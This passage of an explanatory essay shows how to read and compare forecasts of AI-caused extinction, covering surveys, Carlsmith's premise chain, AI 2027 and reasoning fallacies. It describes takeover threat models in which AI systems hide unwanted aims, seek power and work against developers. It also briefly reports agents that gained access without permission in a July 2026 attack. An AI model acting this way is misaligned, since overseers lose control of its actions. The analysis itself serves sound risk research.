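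The verb in a warning also affects what it claims. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) uses "could" in its headline. Read literally, this is the chance that AI will have the power to kill everyone. Several governments could kill millions of people tomorrow with nuclear weapons, but the chance that they will is far smaller. TMTPost gives Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI will kill everyone, which is a much stronger claim.

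### The time span and the yearly rate

Hubinger spoke about ten years, and the tournament about the period to 2100. One way to compare such forecasts is to convert each into a yearly rate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same, p, in every year. To get through n years, people have to get through each of them in turn, and the chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the chance of catastrophe over the whole period, then 1 − P = (1 − p)^n, and so

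p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For a 10% chance over ten years, the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, which gives a yearly rate of 1.05%.

| Forecast of extinction caused by AI | Total | Years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | 10 | More than 1.05%, or 1 in 95 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | 75 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 75 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

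The 75 years come from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a three-year project that reported in October 2026. The commission had no historical record of extinctions to model, so it used the tournament's answers, and Globaia credits the commission with this conversion. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, compared the totals directly and found that Hubinger's figure was over three times the AI experts' figure. The gap grows to about 26 times when the forecasts are compared per year.

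But the factor of 26 holds only if the rate is constant, which is a poor assumption for AI. If Hubinger is right that the danger comes from future self-improving systems and not from existing models, the yearly risk is close to zero now, would jump when someone builds such a system, and might fall again if people learn to control it. Five years with no risk followed by five years at 2.1% a year would also give a total risk of 10% over the decade. Extending his average rate to 2100 would give a 55% chance of extinction, which he never claimed.

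Even the risk of nuclear war, which has a long record of close calls, is not constant. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* models the yearly risk as changing over time and estimates that it has fallen substantially since the Cold War, though too few years have passed since then to say much about its present level.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey did not expect a constant rate from AI either. They estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, defined as one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answers were 0.08%, 1% and 2% if AI progress was slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it was rapid. The rate for each period can be calculated by dividing the chance of avoiding a catastrophe up to the end of the period by the chance of avoiding one up to its start. With rapid progress, for example, dividing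 0.95 by 0.99 gives about a 0.96 chance of avoiding a catastrophe between 2030 and 2050, which is equivalent to a risk of 0.21% a year.

| Period | Yearly rate, slow progress | Yearly rate, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

These figures are rough, since the median for each date may come from a different person. Still, they suggest that experts expect the danger to ease in the second half of the century and, if progress is slow, to peak before then.

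The next ten years are part of the period to 2100, so anyone who gives extinction a 3% chance by 2100 can't give it more than 3% by 2036. Hubinger's figure is therefore at least three times the AI experts' figure for the same ten years, however they would have spread their 3% over the century.

### The conditions

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens. The 2026 survey described slow progress as a world where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress as one where it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' answers for 2050 and 2100 were five times as high for the rapid world as for the slow one. Two people who agree about everything except the speed of AI progress could therefore give very different probabilities of doom.

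A conditional forecast becomes an overall one when someone supplies a probability for the condition. Suppose a reader thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance and, for simplicity, treats slow progress as the only alternative. Using the experts' figures for 2050, the reader's overall probability is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%

Maxwell's phrase "without proper safeguards" matters for the same reason. If Hubinger meant 10% only for a world without them, his overall estimate could be well below 10%, because developers may find safeguards that work.

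Many warnings also assume that nobody acts on them. If governments imposed the temporary ban that Coxon suggested and everybody survived, their survival would be little evidence of whether he was right about the danger of carrying on. A forecaster therefore has to say whether their estimate includes the chance that people heed the warning. Kestin and Soares's audience had to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so the audience's high figures can't be compared with a forecast that doesn't make that assumption.

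### What counts as caused by AI

Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, or a government starts a nuclear war because of a false attack warning from an AI system. Some people would call these AI catastrophes, while others would blame the terrorists and the government. The Lancet Commission lists the malicious use of AI as a threat, but the tournament figures it relied on covered any extinction caused by AI, including cases where nobody meant harm.

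In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 15% chance, assuming rapid progress, that by 2100 a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance that AI would directly cause one. Some respondents attributed most of the total to AI because they thought it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others saw wars and pandemics as substantial risks in their own right. These respondents could agree on the total risk and still give different figures for AI. Asking about all causes as well will show whether they disagree about the total or only about how much of it to attribute to AI.

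### What the famous numbers were answering

Sorting the best-known figures by question removes some of the apparent disagreement. The table gives the outcome in each person's own words where possible.

| Source | Figure | Outcome | Time span stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Elon Musk | 20% | "annihilation" | None |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
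| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | p(doom) | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | p(doom) | None |
| Yann LeCun | No number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Median 5% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Median 3% | Extinction | By 2100 |

One person could hold both Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10%, since things can go really badly without everyone dying. The estimates from the two groups of experts at the bottom of the table are also closer than they look. Converted to yearly rates, 5% over 100 years is about 1 in 1,950, and 3% over 75 years is about 1 in 2,500. The survey asked about a broader outcome, which could easily explain the rest of the gap.

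The sorting also shows that similar estimates can conceal disagreement. Hubinger said more than 10%, and the median among experts in 2026 who assumed rapid progress was nearly the same. But their figure was for the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. For 2050, their median was 5%. Hubinger gave more than twice that for a far worse outcome and an earlier date, so they disagree sharply. Globaia points out that the undated figures cannot be converted to a yearly rate.

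Some large differences remain after every attempt to reconcile them. Nobody in this debate treats a nuclear holocaust as close to certain, so it is hard to define doom in a way that brings LeCun near Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Everyone in the tournament answered the same question with the same deadline, yet the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, did not materially change either side's view.

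### How wording and format move the answers

Even a carefully specified question can get different answers depending on its wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly gave each researcher in their 2023 survey one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The questions differed in the cause or the time limit.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median |
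|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no limit | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| "Future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control" advanced AI, no limit | 661 | 51% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control should have received lower answers than the other question without a time limit. It received higher ones, and the medians showed the same pattern in 2022. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers. A shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

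The same survey found a larger effect for questions about when machines will outperform people at every task. Researchers who were asked how likely this was within a fixed number of years reached 50% at 34 years. Those who were asked when the probability would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Hubinger might likewise give a date other than 2036 if asked when the risk will reach 10%.

The most extreme result comes from members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it first showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction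 from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so their effects cannot be separated. People asked for a percentage may tend to give whole numbers between 1 and 99, while people shown the example of lightning strikes may tend to give tiny fractions. There is no reason to treat either answer as closer to what the respondents really believed, and many of them probably had no settled belief.

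Experts may be less easily moved. An employee of the institute argued, in the discussion below its announcement, that most of the tournament's experts already had views on the subject and that superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but it was a personal opinion, not a test. AI Impacts adds that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good reasons to doubt that the survey's 5% stands for a much smaller number, but they do not show that it is accurate. Ezra Karger, the tournament's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how best to elicit forecasts of this kind.

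An easy precaution is to state every estimate as both a percentage and a frequency. Someone who says 2% should be equally comfortable saying 1 in 50. If 1 in 50 sounds far too high to them, they do not yet have a stable estimate.

### The running claim, rewritten

Hubinger supplied an outcome and a time span. With the conditions and the cause filled in, his claim becomes an answer to this question:

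> What is the probability that, between 8 September 2026 and 8 September 2036, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions will cause the death of every human being, allowing for whatever companies and governments do in the meantime?

The outcome is literal extinction, so neither a catastrophe with survivors nor disempowerment counts. The question is unconditional, so a forecaster has to weigh the chances of slow progress, better safeguards and a ban. It leaves out terrorists who use AI as a weapon, because Hubinger's stated worry was superintelligence that nobody knows how to align. A second question can cover them, and the probability of extinction from either cause can't be lower than the probability from the first alone.

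Hubinger's answer is "more than 10%", which leaves open whether he means 11% or 60%. Those who think he is wrong should give a number too, since "less than 10%" could mean 9% or one in a billion.

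## Checking a scenario step by step

Hubinger gave a number but didn't explain how AI would come to kill everyone, so a reader who wants to check his claim has to fill in the steps. People usually do this by imagining a story. Each detail they add makes the story less likely to come true, though it often makes it feel more likely.

### Why detail convinces people

Two things can't be more probable together than either of them is alone. This is the conjunction rule:

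P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more likely, just as there can't be more rainy Tuesdays than Tuesdays. Yet people often break this rule when the detail fits their picture of the situation. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of these students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Despite their expertise, doctors made the same error 91% of the time when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms.

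Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this can't explain further experiments in which each person saw only one version of the question. One group of students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America in the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. At a forecasting congress in 1982, a group made up mostly of professional analysts put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. A second group gave 0.47% to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, which supplied a reason for the break.

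A detail seems most persuasive when it explains the outcome. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 58% of people thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have both had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. Doomsday stories are full of explanatory details. "An AI pays a laboratory to make a virus that kills everyone" may feel more likely than "AI kills everyone", although the second statement covers the virus and every other method.

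Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible. If every step in a doomsday story is physically possible, the story rebuts the claim that extinction could never happen, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A safer method is to keep only the steps that the outcome needs and give each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith did this for the loss-of-control route in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He used six premises, all of which had to come true by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best people at powerful tasks such as science and strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

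| Premise | Probability if the premises above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
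| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The premises affect one another, but multiplying them is still correct because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The vertical bar means "given".

Carlsmith gave two of the premises a probability of only 40% each. He thought training and testing might remove most unwanted power-seeking before release, and that an AI would need quite specific motives to hide it. He also saw a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) and the end of human control. Serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power.

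The product is very sensitive to small changes. Raising every premise by ten percentage points, and the last one to 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 13%

Lowering every premise by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%, yet differences that small across all the premises change the answer eightfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his results ran from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A shift of ten points per premise would be enough to produce that increase, so it need not reflect a major change of mind.

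He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Hubinger, Yudkowsky and Soares all commented on earlier versions of his report, so their estimates and his are not independent.

Hubinger's estimate is for extinction by 2036, while Carlsmith's is for disempowerment by a later date, so Carlsmith's figure can't simply stand in for Hubinger's. A reader could test Hubinger's claim by changing the date in each of Carlsmith's premises to 2036 and replacing the last premise with "everyone dies". Six premises multiply to 10% if each is about 68% likely, so anyone who accepts "more than 10%" because of this chain must think the steps are, on average, more likely than not. Progress in AI since 2021 makes the first step easier to believe, but the earlier deadline leaves much less time for the later ones.

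### The multiple-stage fallacy

A sceptic can make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

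Yudkowsky thinks Silver pictured the candidate as he was in August 2015 facing the final stages. But a candidate who has already won four contests is evidently stronger than he looked, so he has a better chance of winning the next. People find it hard to allow for this when the earlier victories are still hypothetical.

The effect can be very large. Suppose six steps towards an AI catastrophe each look 50% likely. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 1.6%. But suppose they all depend on whether governments and companies are competent, and a reader thinks this is as likely as not. Each step has a 90% chance if they are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent. Every step still looks 50% likely on its own, but the chance of all six is now

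0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

This is 17 times the first answer, although the probability of each individual step has not changed.

People also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100% because they sound overconfident. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, pointed out that someone who hedges in this way will get an answer of around 1 in 2ⁿ for any claim with n steps, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it came more from the format than from the evidence. Soares was on guard against the fallacy, but his own answer was still lower with six premises (69%) than with three (85% × 95% × 95% ≈ 77%).

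Soares then used the same method to argue against optimism. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who assigns these moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will give humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. His objection is right, but it applies equally to an argument for doom that includes unnecessary steps.

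The summary *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to persuade with a long list of stages. But some claims do have many parts, such as Carlsmith's example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, answered that his probabilities were already conditional, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A single surprising nomination is weak evidence against the method. Dividing a claim into steps is sound as long as the forecaster imagines the earlier steps coming true and is willing to assign a step 95% where the reasons support it.

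Soares and Carlsmith would disagree whatever format they used. Their main crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the whole dispute, is what happens after an AI does enormous damage without killing everyone. Carlsmith expects a fierce backlash, and points to the reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Soares points to Covid-19, which cost some ten trillion dollars, and predicted that even this would not lead the world to stop risky research on viruses. He also doubts there will be many such warnings, because an AI able to do that much damage could usually kill everyone. Carlsmith found this plausible enough to consider raising his probability for the step from damage to disempowerment.

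### Adding up several routes

A step-by-step estimate leaves out every path to disaster that skips one of the steps. For this reason, Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two. His figure also excludes disasters caused by people using AI as a weapon.

If several routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is one minus the chance that they all fail to. Suppose a reader gives 5% to AI systems seizing power, 4% to a pathogen that someone designs with AI, and 3% to a gradual and permanent loss of human control. The total is

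1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 ≈ 11.5%

This reader could judge every story unlikely and still arrive at a probability above 10%. But the 11.5% would not support Hubinger's claim, because the rewritten question leaves out terrorists and any outcome with survivors.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios underrate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A plan with seven steps that each have a 90% chance of success will fail slightly more often than not, even though it sounds safe.

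Adding routes can also produce a wrong estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* shows. Someone who lists ten routes to doom and gives each a modest-sounding 10% gets a total of 65%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. The routes may not be independent either. A working ban on training more powerful systems would block several of them at once, and two stories that differ only in the weapon are largely the same route.

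### A single detailed path

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story of the coming years told almost month by month. Kokotajlo was already known for a similar forecast from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast a "basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed, though the blog belongs to co-author Scott Alexander.

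In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research until its staff can no longer check what the systems are doing. They find signs that the latest model is working against them and must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other they return to a model they can understand, and humanity survives.

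The detail in *AI 2027* makes the proposed dangers easy to see, but it also makes the exact story very unlikely. If a story contains 20 developments, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance. A reader should therefore treat *AI 2027* as one example of a larger class of futures and ask which parts of the story they would all share. For instance, the disaster could still happen without the leak of an internal memo, but not without the AI's hidden aims.

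The authors backed their dates with a mathematical model, and a critic who writes as titotal went through its code. The model used the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together take a limited time:

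T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling took five months, the horizon would become infinite after 50 months. The date would be the same whether AI systems could handle one-second or one-hour tasks at the start, so the assumption about acceleration largely determines the result. The authors defended their approach but conceded that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical path. They also dropped one of their arguments for the acceleration.

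Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. A later update from AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again. But the range remains wide. One of its forecasters gives a 60% chance that the automated coder will arrive by January 2030 and a 20% chance that even this early step in the story will come after January 2035. All these figures assume that companies go as fast as technically possible.

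Several newspapers had reported that the authors were postponing doom. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that these reports contained substantial errors. Some compared the old mode with new medians. The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely year but sees a long tail of later possibilities can have a median years after 2027 without having changed their mind.

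The authors also graded their story and found that AI had progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace they described. They had correctly predicted that coding would be automated in early 2026, but had wrongly expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026. These grades are good evidence about the speed of AI progress, but they provide little evidence about the steps that extinction depends on, such as whether a very capable AI would hide its aims and whether it could kill everyone.

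### An end point without a path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the details of the path to extinction hardly matter. They offer the book's extinction story only as an illustration. They compare their argument to a prediction about chess, where a beginner playing the best program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from the familiar problem that training can instil the wrong aims. They think a superintelligence would probably end up with strange aims, and that it would pursue them with the energy and materials that people need to live. Such a system could outwit people, and after a takeover nobody could correct a mistake. Developers would therefore have to get its aims right on the "first critical try", a phrase that Growiec and Prettner (2026) relay in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

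This form of argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon, so it avoids the conjunction fallacy at the final stage. But it still requires every earlier step to hold, and each can be challenged.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about strange aims with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people invented contraception. Carlsmith doubted the analogy in his exchange with Soares, because no one was guiding natural selection to prevent this result, whereas developers can watch for unwanted aims and change the training. Several theorems support the claim that a wide range of aims leads to seeking power, but Thorstad raises five challenges to them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. A result about most possible aims need not hold for the aims that training produces, because developers don't pick those aims at random.

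The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with similar resources, which a sceptic would dispute. Even the best chess program can't win if it starts with only a king. People already control the power stations, factories and armies, so an AI would need a way to overcome that advantage before its intelligence could decide the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources over the internet, pay people to act for it and invent technologies that nobody has foreseen. This is possible, but how likely it is depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments, equipment and time. Extinction could also come well after a takeover, and Growiec and Prettner distinguish this from immediate extinction. In that case, the book could be right even if Hubinger's deadline was wrong.

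The book's title begins with "if", so Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike Hubinger, are making a conditional forecast. Two people can both answer 10% to the rewritten question and still disagree about that forecast. One might think superintelligence has a 10.5% chance of arriving by 2036 and, if it arrives, a 95% chance of killing everyone. The other might put the chance of arrival at 50% and the chance of extinction afterwards at 20%. The first person almost agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence, while the second thinks humanity would probably survive it.

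### The case that the links will fail

Narayanan and Kapoor present the strongest case against these chains in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the world, but over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and retrained staff, which took about 40 years. An invention has to become a product, then people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Better AI does not speed up all of these stages. The process is slower still in important uses, where mistakes can do serious harm. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked good in development but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital.

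Narayanan and Kapoor examine the step from a capable AI to a powerful one. They argue that a company would not put an AI in charge of important decisions until it had worked reliably in less important ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up while people can still correct it. Developers can also limit a system's access, monitor its actions and build in automatic shut-offs. None of these safeguards requires anyone to solve alignment first. People can also use AI for defence, they add, so the contest would be between AI and people equipped with AI.

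They refuse to put probabilities on such outcomes, but Carlsmith's table shows how much their argument could matter. If it persuades a reader to assign only 10% each to the chance of a trillion dollars of damage and the chance that the damage grows into disempowerment, the final probability falls from 5% to about 0.2%.

The argument works best where people decide how much access an AI gets. It is weaker where competition rewards haste, or where a system gains access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Slow adoption in hospitals also doesn't slow an AI inside the company that built it. If AI systems can greatly accelerate AI research there, their abilities could outpace the cautious rollout that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed at which AI spreads through the economy and the speed at which its abilities grow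 as separate cruxes, so a reader can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still be unsure how fast abilities will grow.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Most of these chains lead to a sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a slower kind of catastrophe. In her accumulating version, AI contributes to many smaller problems, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. These problems weaken institutions and make one another worse, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

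Carlsmith's method suits this kind of catastrophe badly, because no individual harm is necessary. Collapse depends mainly on whether societies repair damage faster than it builds up. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage every year and institutions collapse at 100. If people repair 30% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at about 33. If they repair only 5%, it passes 100 in the fourteenth year. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real society, but the example shows why even a long list of harms does not establish that collapse is coming. Anyone who believes the accumulating version also has to explain why repair would fail.

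Even a collapse would usually leave survivors, so Kasirzadeh's version is a better argument for existential catastrophe in the broad sense than for Hubinger's claim. It also unfolds slowly, which makes it less likely to cause extinction by 2036 on its own.

### Finding the weakest link

The weakest link is the necessary step with the lowest probability once all the earlier steps have happened. In Hubinger's claim it may well be the last one, from AI systems that people can't control to the death of every human being by September 2036. The following checks help to find it in any scenario:

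1. Cross out every detail that could change without preventing the outcome. Names, dates and weapons usually go.
2. Estimate each remaining step while imagining that the earlier ones have already happened. If they came as a surprise, ask what that would reveal about the world.
3. Compare the estimates with those of someone who disagrees, and look for the largest ratio. A disagreement between 2% and 20% changes the product tenfold, while one between 60% and 90% changes it by half.
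4. At that step, ask who would try to stop the catastrophe, what they could do and why it might not work.
5. Look for routes that avoid the step, and add them only as far as they don't overlap.
6. Write a chain for survival as well. If doom comes out at 5% and survival at 22.5%, the steps in at least one of the chains need more work.

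## Setting a starting probability when there is no precedent

A reader who has checked every step of a doomsday scenario still needs a starting probability, and no past case supplies one. In 2023 the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen thought that people who know so little about the future should stop dwelling on any one version of it. Another blogger, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, accused him of a fallacy.

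### The exchange between Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) compared AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of the changes printing would bring, and Cowen thinks nobody today can foresee the long-term effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone. He also warned that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. In a later post, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he said the worriers need to make a more convincing case.

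Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, named for the mistake of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was safe to ignore just because they didn't know what to expect. He also recalled doctors who said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied the question. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%.

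Cowen expected great upheaval, had funded some work on alignment, and never wrote that everything would be fine. His main reason for going ahead was that the stable world of recent decades was ending anyway, so we could not keep things as they were. That argument is about what to do, and it could be right even if the risk is 5%. But he also predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, and a true agnostic can't predict that. Also, "AI kills everyone" is not a specific scenario, since many paths could lead to it.

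Pessimists can also make the mistake of treating our ignorance as evidence that doom is likely. For example, they might argue that a powerful AI would almost certainly leave no one alive because almost every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms contains no living people. This would follow if the AI picked an arrangement at random. But it would start from a world full of people, with aims that came from training on human writing, and those facts might make survival slightly or much more likely.

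### Why ignorance alone gives no number

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to all the possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works well for dice, where each face gets one sixth because the faces are alike in every way that affects the throw. The possible futures of AI have no such natural list, so the probabilities depend on who writes the list.

| List of outcomes | Entries | Share for extinction |
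|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies; not everyone dies | 2 | 50% |
| Extinction; permanent AI control; stalled AI progress; life much as now; great prosperity | 5 | 20% |
| The same five, with "life much as now" and "great prosperity" each divided into three versions | 9 | 11% |

Nobody has learned anything about AI between the second list and the third. A pessimist could divide extinction into four causes and leave the other outcomes whole. That list would have eight entries, four of them deadly, which brings the probability of extinction back to 50%. Alexander made the same objection to one reading of Cowen. If the starship's crew might be scientists, missionaries, traders or any of a hundred other things, the chance that they will kill us seems to be only 1%, and a writer who listed more possibilities could get it below 0.5%.

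Yet Alexander has a rule of this kind himself. He thinks that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. This is harmless for a single nonsense statement, but it fails when statements are connected. Suppose a reader gives 50% to AI killing everyone by 2031 and 50% to AI killing everyone by 2036. The later deadline includes the earlier one, so these numbers imply that there is no risk in the five years between. Giving each year its own 50% is no better, since the risk over a decade then comes to 99.9%. Alexander reached his own 33% for AI by thinking about the subject, not by applying the rule, and he demanded that anyone with a different number think about it too.

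### Choosing a reference class

Past cases might give a better starting probability than pure ignorance, if people could agree on which ones to count. Alexander offered two classes of cases to show how much the answers can differ. By his count, people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed humanity. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has followed a less intelligent one, and each time the older species disappeared. Sceptics often use a third class, past prophecies of doom.

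A raw frequency of 0% or 100% is too confident when the cases are few. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary case of each kind. After s extinctions in n cases, it gives the next case a probability of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Raw frequency | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | About 100 | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| Species followed by a more intelligent one | About 12 | 12 | 100% | 93% |
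| Prophecies of human extinction | Many | 0 | 0% | Close to 0% |

None of these classes fits well. Most inventions, such as the plough, could never have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is little comfort about one that might. A narrower class of technologies that could kill a large part of humanity might contain only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Laplace's rule then gives 1 in 4, but that figure comes almost entirely from the imaginary cases the rule adds. In the class of species, some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones instead of being wiped out by them. People have also wiped out the dodo, while rats and crows thrive among them. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, objects to taking reassurance from failed prophecies, since a correct one would have left nobody to record it.

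Alexander notes that users of the web forum LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can always respond with another class. The problem also arises with ordinary forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* relays an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. People asking in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. But the problem is worse for AI. The choice of data might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%, whereas for AI it can change the answer from about 1% to 93%.

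A good reference class resembles the new case in what causes the outcome, as well as on the surface. The inventions were tools, which do nothing unless someone uses them, while the successor species competed on their own for food and land. People who argue about which class to use are therefore arguing about whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or a competitor. That question, unlike the choice of class, can be informed by evidence about AI systems.

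### Whether such probabilities mean anything

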